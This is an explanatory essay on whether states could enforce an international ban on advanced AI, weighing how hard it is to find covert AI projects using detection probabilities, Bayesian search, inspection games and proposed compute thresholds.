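# Proving that no secret AI project exists versus hiding one: does the difference make AI denial harder than military dominance?

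## The claim that denial needs a smaller lead, and the objection from hidden projects

AI denial is a policy in which a state or coalition of states keeps others from building AI systems above some limit. It is part of a wider debate, mostly about the United States and China, over what a country could do with a lead in AI. Much of that debate concerns superintelligence, AI that substantially outperforms human experts at everything of strategic importance. Some writers expect superintelligence to give its owner military supremacy, while others fear that nobody could control it. Either belief gives a government a reason to stop foreign projects, and the proposals have become concrete. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, published a plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

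The enforcer is the state or coalition that tries to keep others below the limit. A rival is a state that might secretly break the limit, and a covert project is AI development above the limit that the rival hides from the enforcer.

Whether anyone can hide such a project depends on its physical size. Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips that work together in data centers, which are very large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. This computing capacity is usually called compute, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes the current path to breakthrough AI as a matter of amassing it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Because the world has many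 kinds of AI chips, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). For example, a hundred chips that each work at half the speed of an H100 count as 50 H100e.

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which a rule bans AI work or requires monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence research, has drafted an agreement under which developers would report every training run above 10^22 FLOP to inspectors. Sixteen H100 chips at full speed would reach that total in about a week.

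### Two uses of a lead

A leading state could use its advantage to defeat its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI systems speed up their own development fast enough. The standard term for such a position is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Such an advantage is very hard to gain over a nuclear power, which could retaliate with whatever warheads survived an attack. However, AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger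 Nuclear Deterrence* contends that cheap, AI-designed military hardware could weaken this protection by the mid-2030s.

The leader could also pursue the narrower goal of denial, which means only stopping its rivals from building dangerous AI. The lower-bar claim holds that denial takes a smaller margin than dominance, where the margin is how far ahead the enforcer must be, in capability or in time, to reach its goal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at several months or more in May 2026, and described a lead of 12 to 24 months as possible if Washington tightened its export controls. A lead of that size might be too small for dominance but enough for denial.

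No single author states the lower-bar claim in full. One has to assemble it from several writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, comes closest. Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition of the term too vague to apply and replaces it with a test of whether an actor can halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and whether it would plausibly have the political will to do so. An actor can pass this test without winning a battle. In Pimpale's view, an enforceable treaty that set up one international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defect, would give its leading members a decisive advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by researchers at the think tank RAND, also interprets Bostrom's term as including the power to prevent others from catching up. On this reading, denial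 is a way to achieve dominance as well as a substitute for it, and the claim that denial needs a smaller lead means that the enforcer could shut down a rival's AI programme some time before it could defeat the rival's army.

One reason the programme would be the easier target is that dominance has an extra step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists the hurdles for an American project that seeks unilateral control over AI. Among them, it separates keeping the lead from converting that lead into a decisive advantage over other actors. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks. A state that had AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and the conversion could fail. Denial skips much of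 this because the enforcer needs only the means to find and stop one kind of industrial activity, not a new army.

That activity also depends on very few suppliers. According to MIRI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines these plants need, and two or three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. China has its own supply chain, but it is small. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

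The last reason is that data centers are visible. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh notes that they are large and run hot, and thinks American intelligence agencies could identify a high proportion of the world's compute without foreign cooperation. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2040 plan, estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another.

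All this makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. Aschenbrenner gives a figure for the lead that dominance needs, but none of these writers gives one for denial. Marsh describes a strategy in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and sabotages uncooperative projects, but the leader would spend that year on safety research, so the figure is little guide to how large a lead sabotage requires. Nor does Aschenbrenner treat denial as the less demanding goal. In *Situational Awareness*, the leading democracies impose safety rules on the world from a position of strength, on the model of a nuclear nonproliferation regime ultimately backed by American military power. Dan Hendrycks, whose strategy has the great powers deter each other's AI bids by threatening sabotage, says in remarks quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation that his nonproliferation measures do not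 aim to restrict other superpowers, since that "seems harder". He means harder than keeping weapons-grade AI from terrorists, so the remark doesn't settle whether restricting a superpower is harder than defeating it militarily.

Denial also risks retaliation. Pimpale notes that any route to decisive advantage must disable or discourage a second strike, or the threat of one will deter the attempt. A nuclear-armed rival might treat an attack on its data centers as an act of war, in which case the enforcer would still have to deal with the rival's military.

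### The objection in four premises

Another objection is that the enforcer might not find every secret project, even if it could stop any it found. MIRI reports hearing this often, usually as the claim that China would sign an agreement, start a secret project and never get caught. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) compares the prospect to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet nuclear arms control. It adds that the arms-control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability.

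In 1949, American and British weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive samples in the weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, and Washington learned of a test that Moscow had kept secret. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that a breakthrough in AI would leave an equivalent trace. The comparison is a little unfair to AI denial, because the filters detected a finished bomb, while an enforcer of AI denial looks for a project still in development. But if the enforcer misses the project, there may be no later evidence to reveal it.

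Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Denial fails if one significant covert project survives.
2. The enforcer must therefore find every such project.
3. The rival needs to hide only one.
4. So denial needs a larger margin than the lower-bar claim allows.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as "significant". A hidden room with sixteen chips would survive any search and probably threatens nobody, so the premise needs a minimum size, which depends on what a project could achieve with the compute it managed to hide. The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to achieve little. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret effort under the group's proposed agreement would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. To win, such an effort must stay undetected and also progress fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts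 the chance of both at less than 10 percent in its scenario. Critics reply that a better algorithm could make the hardware gap irrelevant. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest machines. If that happened, a project of the minimum size would be too small for any inspector to find.

Premise 2 moves from "no project may survive" to "the enforcer must find every project", which doesn't strictly follow, because the enforcer can also stop a project by cutting off its supply of chips. This works even when nobody knows where the site is, provided the enforcer can account for nearly all the chips that factories have made. MIRI's plan relies heavily on this method but accepts that some chips would be missed, and its post gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. Whether that many matter depends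 again on the minimum size, and on how large a risk of failure the enforcer will accept.

To hide even one project, as premise 3 requires, a rival must conceal chips, buildings, a power supply and skilled staff for as long as the work lasts. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation, with a median near 1.5 million H100e. This assumes that China began a year before an agreement and executed the plan competently. The median is three times the top of MIRI's range, but the two figures measure different things. MIRI's guess is for chips still unmonitored once verification is running. The AI Futures Project's estimate makes no allowance for the chance that the enforcer discovers the project afterwards, and it applies to a future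 in which the world's total stock of compute is much bigger. The team reports substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions among its members.

Premise 4 follows from the first three only with two further assumptions. Because it compares denial with dominance, it assumes that dominance does not require a similar search, but it may if an attacker must locate a rival's hidden nuclear forces. It also assumes that a harder search requires a longer lead. A lead may reduce some of the difficulty, since better AI could search satellite images or intercepted messages more thoroughly, but it will not remove all of it. An enforcer two years ahead still cannot see inside a building it has no right to enter, and one with inspection rights might need no lead at all.

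### Three things that "proving no project exists" can mean

To prove beyond doubt that no secret project exists, the enforcer would have to rule out every hiding place, and no search of a large country can do that. Governments rarely get such certainty even about things that exist. According to the Modern War Institute article, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe in the Soviet bomb until they saw intelligence corroborating the radioactive samples. If denial needed such proof, the objection would succeed, but the same objection would also succeed against every arms control agreement.

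High confidence is a weaker standard than proof, and it is the one MIRI adopts. The enforcer collects evidence from many sources until the chance of a significant hidden project falls below a level it can tolerate. The strength of the objection then depends on how likely each method is to detect a hidden project and how much harm a missed one would do.

Detection in time to act is a different standard, because an enforcer that eventually discovers every violation may still fail if the rival finishes first. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a delay of several days could be too long. By then, AI systems that improve one another might complete the decisive stage, or the violator might copy its models and research insights elsewhere just before its data centers come under attack. This danger comes from large stocks of compute that a state could quickly redirect to forbidden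 research. A covert project with a thirtieth of the compute should move more slowly, other things being equal, and leave the enforcer more time. So the enforcer may need to react within days at sites it already knows about, but could perhaps take months to find a small hidden one.

### Agreed and imposed regimes

Under an agreed regime, the rival consents to the limit and to checks on its own compliance. The 2040 plan takes this form, and so does MIRI's draft, which provides for cameras in chip factories and suggests auditors inside AI companies. Shared fear of the technology can substitute for a lead here, since governments that expect superintelligence to kill everyone have their own reasons to stop. Under an imposed regime, the rival hasn't consented, so the enforcer must rely on national technical means (satellites, signals interception and other methods a state can use without the other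 side's permission), and then on sabotage or force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a balance built on threats of sabotage stays stable only with high visibility into AI projects. Visibility is probably high while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but the paper cautions that this could change.

Marsh distinguishes two suspicions that could wreck a deal. Each side may suspect the other of hiding compute in a secret data center, or of using its declared chips for forbidden training. Inspectors can check the declared chips. Satellites can locate a data center but cannot easily show whether its machines are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. An enforcer without access may therefore have to either tolerate a large data center or attack it, and Marsh thinks sabotage could plausibly lead to a world war.

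MIRI describes a middle option it calls "verification at gunpoint", in which a coalition tells other states to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure. The burden of proof then shifts from the enforcer, which no longer has to find a hidden project, to the rival, which has to show that it has none. An honest rival may be unable to convince a suspicious enforcer, and would then face the same threat as one that is hiding a project.

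The published estimates of what a rival could hide come almost entirely from plans for regimes that countries have agreed to. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent assumes that the United States carries out the 2040 plan's policies competently, and MIRI's guess assumes a working inspection system. An enforcer acting without consent should expect to miss more, and this is the case where the claim that denial needs a smaller lead is boldest.

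## The arithmetic of finding every site and hiding one

How often an enforcer would miss a hidden project depends partly on how many sites the rival has, and having more sites does not always help the rival. Suppose the rival has n hidden sites, and the enforcer has the same chance p of finding each one, independently of the others. The enforcer then finds all of them with probability p^n and none of them with probability (1 − p)^n.

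With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the enforcer finds all ten sites about 35 percent of the time. In the other 65 percent, at least one site survives. This is the objection from hidden projects. However, the chance that the enforcer finds none is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so it almost always learns that the rival is cheating.

| Chance of finding each site | Number of sites | Enforcer finds all | Enforcer finds at least one |
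|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10% | 10 | almost 0% | 65% |

To have a 90 percent chance of finding all ten sites, the enforcer needs a 99 percent chance of finding each one. It needs only about a 21 percent chance at each site to be equally likely to find at least one.

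### One survivor or complete secrecy

Spreading out therefore helps a rival that needs only one site to survive, but hurts a rival that needs every site to stay hidden. What the rival needs depends on what the enforcer can do after its first find. If the enforcer can only sabotage the site it has found while work continues elsewhere, the rival fails only if every site is found, which has probability p^n. But if a single find gives the enforcer the right to inspect the whole country, or a reason to use force against the whole programme, then every site must stay hidden and the rival's chance of success is (1 − p)^n.

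*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) analyses a game that ends when the inspector detects a violation. This rule suits arms control because an identified violator then faces much tighter surveillance. In several earlier models, the game continues after a detection.

In an intermediate case, the first find makes the remaining sites easier to find but doesn't end the programme. Suppose the enforcer starts with a 30 percent chance of finding each of ten sites. It will find at least one about 97 percent of the time. If that find opens the country to inspectors who have a 95 percent chance of finding each remaining site, the enforcer ends up with all ten about 68 percent of the time, compared with about six times in a million without inspectors. At least one site still goes unfound roughly one time in three, so the enforcer does much better if the first find makes the rival's government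 give up the whole programme.

Dividing a project also makes each site smaller, which lowers p. Suppose the enforcer has a 50 percent chance of finding one large site. Splitting it into ten helps the rival stay hidden only if the chance of finding each small site falls below about 6.7 percent, since the chance that all ten stay hidden is then 0.933^10, or about 50 percent. A site a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the electricity, but it still needs guards, deliveries and staff who keep quiet, so the chance of finding it may not fall that far.

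The finds are also unlikely to be independent. Sites in one programme probably share suppliers, managers and security rules, so a single defector might reveal all ten, or one good method of concealment might protect them all. In the extreme case, with p = 0.9, the enforcer finds all ten sites 90 percent of the time and none 10 percent of the time. Compared with independent finds, this is much better for an enforcer that must find every site and much worse for an enforcer that needs to find only one.

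### What an empty search proves

Most searches for secret projects will find nothing, and the enforcer then has to decide how reassured to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer from two inputs. The prior is the enforcer's estimate, before the search, of the probability that a covert project exists. The detection probability is the chance that the search would find a project if there were one.

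Suppose the prior is 20 percent and the detection probability is 90 percent. Out of 100 such situations, 20 contain a project, and the search finds 18 of these and misses 2. The other 80 contain no project. The search therefore comes back empty 82 times, and a project exists in 2 of those cases, which is 2.4 percent. With a detection probability of only 50 percent, the search would miss 10 projects and come back empty 90 times, leaving a chance of 11 percent. (Both sums leave out false alarms, which are findings that point to a covert project where there is none.) In general:

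remaining chance = prior × miss rate ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

where the miss rate is one minus the detection probability. The result reaches zero only if the prior was already zero or the search could not possibly miss. A second, independent search of the same 90 percent quality would reduce 2.4 percent to about 0.25 percent, and a third would reduce it again, but each search only multiplies the odds by the miss rate. An enforcer that demands proof of absence is asking for a number this formula cannot produce.

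The prior probability that a secret project exists matters as much as the search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions 90 percent confidence as a level that a verifying state might consider sufficient. If the prior is 20 percent, an empty search gives 90 percent confidence that no project exists when its probability of detecting one is at least 56 percent. A prior of 50 percent raises that requirement to 89 percent, and a prior of 80 percent raises it to 97 percent. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same empty search because one was more suspicious of the rival beforehand. No search result can settle that initial disagreement, since it comes from judgments about the rival's motives and resources.

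The detection probability is also a judgment, and a wrong one can mislead a search for years. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and four rounds of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to decide where to look next, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They drew 75,000 possible positions within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known location. For each failed search, they multiplied each position's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. Positions in a searched area lost weight but never fell to zero, and positions elsewhere gained weight.

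One of those failed searches had used two ships to listen for the acoustic beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues estimated that the ships had a 90 percent chance of detecting a working beacon if they passed close enough, and that each beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the search had a 92 percent chance of detecting at least one. If they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72 percent. The team settled on 77 percent. Both beacons had apparently failed, and the wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly.

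Because the team doubted the beacons, they also produced a map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability part of this map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after one week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as cleared.

An enforcer could easily make the same mistake. If it thinks its search has a 90 percent chance of detecting a project when the true chance is 50 percent, it will put the remaining chance that a project exists at 2.4 percent instead of 11 percent. Stone and colleagues report that detection estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic, so they capped theirs at 90 percent. An intelligence agency that has never found a secret AI data center has even less experience against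 which to calibrate its estimate.

### Methods that fail together

The beacons also show why adding a second method may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose an enforcer has six methods, each of which misses a hidden project half the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a single cause, such as exceptionally good secrecy, defeats all six, the chance that they all miss it rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.016, or about 11 percent.

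When all the methods can fail from a shared cause, adding more hardly helps. A seventh method of the same quality would lower the joint miss rate from 11.4 to 10.7 percent, and further methods could never bring it below 10 percent. Halving the chance of the shared cause would lower the rate to 6.5 percent with only the original six methods. Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance in their calculation. Aircraft had searched almost six days for floating debris before finding any, which seemed very unlikely if the search was working as expected, so the team assigned a 70 percent chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons.

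Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for an international agreement on AI. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, once fully built, could verify compliance without the others.

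This independence looks doubtful for finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. They say much the same of interviews, which depend on whether the accomplices can lie without detection. A rival that picked a small and loyal staff would weaken both layers at once, along with intelligence work that relies on informants, though not hacking or signals interception.

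The three hardware layers also share a weakness. A sensor on a declared chip cannot detect a chip that never reached a declared data center, so all three layers probably need some way of checking where chips went to rule out hidden clusters. If that check fails, they fail together. Baker and colleagues expect rivals to be able to get around the hardware layers until research on them makes substantial progress, so an enforcer that had to begin now would rely mostly on the personnel layers. If, for illustration, each of the three personnel layers missed half of all projects, together they would miss 12.5 percent if they were independent and 50 percent if a loyal staff could defeat all three at once.

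The rival can also choose how to cheat. It might lie about what it does with declared chips, run undeclared work in a known data center, or build a secret cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will take the route most likely to stay hidden, so the whole regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. An enforcer with a 95 percent chance of catching misuse of declared chips and a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster would therefore have about a 40 percent chance of catching such a violator. This is a simplification, since a hidden cluster may cost the rival far more than a false report. Still, better monitoring of declared data centers alone mostly gives a determined rival a reason to build elsewhere.

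### An adversary that must stay hidden

Some researchers on AI verification think that the side hiding a violation, rather than the side looking for it, has to succeed every time. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which is about stopping secret data transfers at a monitored site, argues that this makes arms control the reverse of ordinary computer security, where an attacker can try as often as it likes and has to succeed only once. A state that has agreed to monitoring loses if it is caught cheating once. The enforcer can keep adding imperfect layers of detection, and the state has to get past all of them every time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, concludes that such a covert adversary is far less costly to defend against than an openly malicious one.

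The idea comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* studies parties who compute something together without trusting each other, and who are willing to cheat only if they can avoid being caught. In the basic method, one party sends two scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens one at random to check it. A sender who tampered with one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught. Sending ten copies raises the chance to nine in ten. The simplest version takes about twice the work of a method that assumes everyone follows the rules, and every version is much more efficient than methods that protect against an attacker who doesn't care about being caught.

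Random checks on AI chips would use the same principle. If a fraction p of all computing jobs breaks the rules, n random checks catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation if 1 percent of jobs break the rules, and 3,000 checks have the same chance if 0.1 percent do. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many jobs the data center runs, so monitoring a very large site need not cost much more than monitoring a small one.

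The method works badly against a single hidden building. If a country has 100,000 buildings that could hold the project, inspecting 1,000 at random gives a 1 percent chance of finding it, and a 95 percent chance requires inspecting 95,000. One commenter on the working draft objects that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can create data centers that the verifier does not know about. The draft's author agrees, but treats the problem as out of scope and more political than technical. The claim that covert adversaries take little effort to guard against is therefore well supported for chips the enforcer can already monitor, but much less so for a secret site. Every delivery, new employee and intercepted message might expose a secret site, and these chances accumulate over the years, but the enforcer cannot draw them at random from a complete list.

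Another commenter doubts the claim even for monitored chips. The draft proposes that AI agents inspect samples of the work, and the commenter expects so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade the verifier to ignore them. A reply adds that a cheater could let the checks flag its violations, as long as the total stayed within the normal range of errors. If 1,000 checks each have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest state will trigger about ten, and one detected violation would raise the total to about eleven. Aumann and Lindell's definition excludes this problem by requiring that a protocol announce cheating only when a party has really cheated. The draft acknowledges the problem and proposes that both sides agree in advance on a procedure for investigating each anomaly until they can attribute it to error or malice.

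This objection has less force against hidden sites, because a building with thousands of undeclared AI chips has few innocent explanations, unlike an odd sensor reading. The difficulty comes earlier, when the enforcer has only a suspicious satellite image and must convince others that it justifies an inspection. Cryptographers have worked on a version of this problem. *Calling Out Cheaters* notes that in the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot convince a third party, such as a judge. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can publish and nobody can forge, and argues that with it even a small chance of detection will discourage cheating. Satellite images are never as conclusive as such a certificate.

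A covert adversary also may not stay cautious. Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed in their model, and that some parties will decide the benefits justify the risk of being caught. A government that expects superintelligence to give it military supremacy might accept a large risk.

### Inspection games

So far p has been a fixed number, as it was for the aircraft wreck, but a rival can move its project to avoid the searchers. Suppose it can hide the project in any of ten places, and the enforcer can search only three. If the enforcer always searches the three most likely places, the rival will use another and avoid detection. If the enforcer picks three at random, it finds the project 30 percent of the time wherever the rival hides it. The rival can keep the enforcer's chance at 30 percent by choosing its hiding place at random, so neither side can do better against a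 competent opponent.

Mathematicians call such a problem an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a problem in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that, ideally, makes the other party obey. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s.

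A classic example by the mathematician Melvin Dresher concerns when to inspect. The inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the inspector's visits and cheats at most once. Take the smallest version, with two periods and one inspection. The enforcer loses 1 if the rival cheats without detection, gains 1 if it catches the rival, and gets 0 if the rival never cheats. An inspection always detects cheating in the same period. The enforcer's payoffs depend on what the two sides do in the first period:

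| | Rival obeys in period 1 | Rival cheats in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Enforcer waits | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the enforcer has used its only inspection, so the rival can safely cheat in period 2. The bottom left entry is 0 because the enforcer still has its inspection for the last period and the rival knows it.

Suppose the enforcer inspects in period 1 with probability x. If the rival obeys in period 1, the enforcer's average payoff is −x. If the rival cheats, it is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. The enforcer should choose x so that the rival does equally well either way, which means −x = 2x − 1, and x = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the rival should cheat in period 1 with probability 1/3. The enforcer's average payoff is then −1/3.

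When both sides play this way, the rival cheats successfully four times in nine, gets caught once in nine, and never cheats in the other four. The enforcer's single inspection is therefore more useful as a threat than for catching the rival, which is why the enforcer should hold it back two times out of three.

Von Stengel's general solution also covers longer games. With ten periods and one inspection, the enforcer's average payoff is about −0.82, not much better than the −1 it would get with no inspections. With five inspections it is about −0.20, so inspecting half the periods removes about four-fifths of the loss. Von Stengel also lets the other side cheat several times for different rewards, as when someone steals nuclear material in small amounts until there is enough for a bomb. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This would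 help an enforcer worried about a rival that diverts chips in small batches, because the enforcer would not know how many batches it had already missed.

The enforcer can improve its position by publicly committing to a probability of inspection in each period without revealing the actual dates. Von Stengel shows that a rival that believes this commitment will obey for as long as inspections remain. In the two-period example, the rival would then cheat only if the enforcer had used its inspection in the first period, so the chance of any cheating falls from five in nine to one in three. Heavier penalties also change the balance.

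These results are limited because they assume that an inspection in the right period always succeeds. Von Stengel mentions work by Rinderle that allows for missed violations and false alarms. The assumption is reasonable for a declared data center, since the inspectors know where to go. For an undeclared site, the enforcer must first choose the right building. If it has no right to enter, it can commit only to a random schedule of satellite passes and other remote searches, each of which may cover the site without detecting it.

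## How the compute threshold decides what must be found

In an inspection game, both sides know what counts as a violation. For hidden AI projects, the compute threshold determines which ones are significant, and therefore how large a site the enforcer has to look for. If the smallest forbidden project needs 80,000 chips, the enforcer is looking for a site that uses as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, but a project that needs only 80 chips fits in a shipping container.

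*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, gives two conditions for a threshold to work. Advanced models must require large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model someone could train below the threshold must be harmless. Raising the threshold makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, which may explain why published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

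### The proposed limits

The lowest limit is in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, and put every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents under inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, but a later survey of such proposals, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), lists it as a ban. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets its ban at 10^27 FLOP. According to the same survey, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues does too.

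| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, registration or licence above | Rules on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (as an example) | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100e), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000 H100e) |
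| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100e), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000 H100e) |

The speed rules in the last column apply to hardware, so an inspector can check them before anyone has finished a forbidden training run. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to running a trained AI rather than training one.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Their ban would therefore have outlawed a model that already existed, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs about 300 times larger. They set the monitoring threshold at 16 H100e partly because that many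 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own them, and partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

### How long a site needs to reach each limit

A limit on total FLOP does not by itself determine the size of a site, because a small site can reach any total if it runs long enough. The table below assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, and that the whole site works on a single training run without interruption.

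| Site | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 H100e | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

These times could be overestimates. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the chip's peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, each chip works about 2.5 times as fast, so a site of 1,000 H100e would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days instead of 29.

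If the enforcer assumes that a rival will run its site for at most a year, it can work out the smallest site that could pass each limit. At the slower rate, one chip does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a rival would need about 80 chips to pass 10^24 FLOP, about 800 to pass 10^25, and about 80,000 to pass 10^27. A rival willing to run the site for longer needs fewer chips, and could pass 10^27 in five years with about 16,000. But a longer run leaves more time for someone to discover the site, and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

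MIRI's draft also sets a stricter limit for existing models. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can continue training these, so the draft bans further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would pass this limit in about six months at the slower rate and in 73 days at the faster one. The ban applies everywhere, but the draft does not require monitoring of a site with only sixteen chips, so a rival could break the rule at a site that inspectors had no duty to find. Scher and colleagues accept that the monitoring threshold might have to drop, for example to 8 H100e.

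### What satellites and power records reveal

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding sites that are already hidden. They conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden sites becomes unworkable first. Inspectors can watch each known chip separately, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still possible. Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings they could be mistaken for.

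Outsiders can learn a great deal about the largest data centers. In *Google Omaha*, an entry in its public directory, the research group Epoch AI estimates that one data center in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, uses 237 MW for its computers and cost $9 billion. The group based these estimates on satellite images, regulatory filings, information on which chips were available, and a model that infers power use from cooling equipment.

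The cooling equipment matters most, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW per H100e, so a site of 10,000 H100e has to remove about 10 MW of heat. It uses rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of those at or below that size do, so a set of towers beside such a small building is unusual. This narrows the search, but 3 percent of several million buildings is still a very large number. Koopmanschap and Barten add that towers at this scale are tall and stand on the ground, unlike the smaller rooftop units on some commercial buildings.

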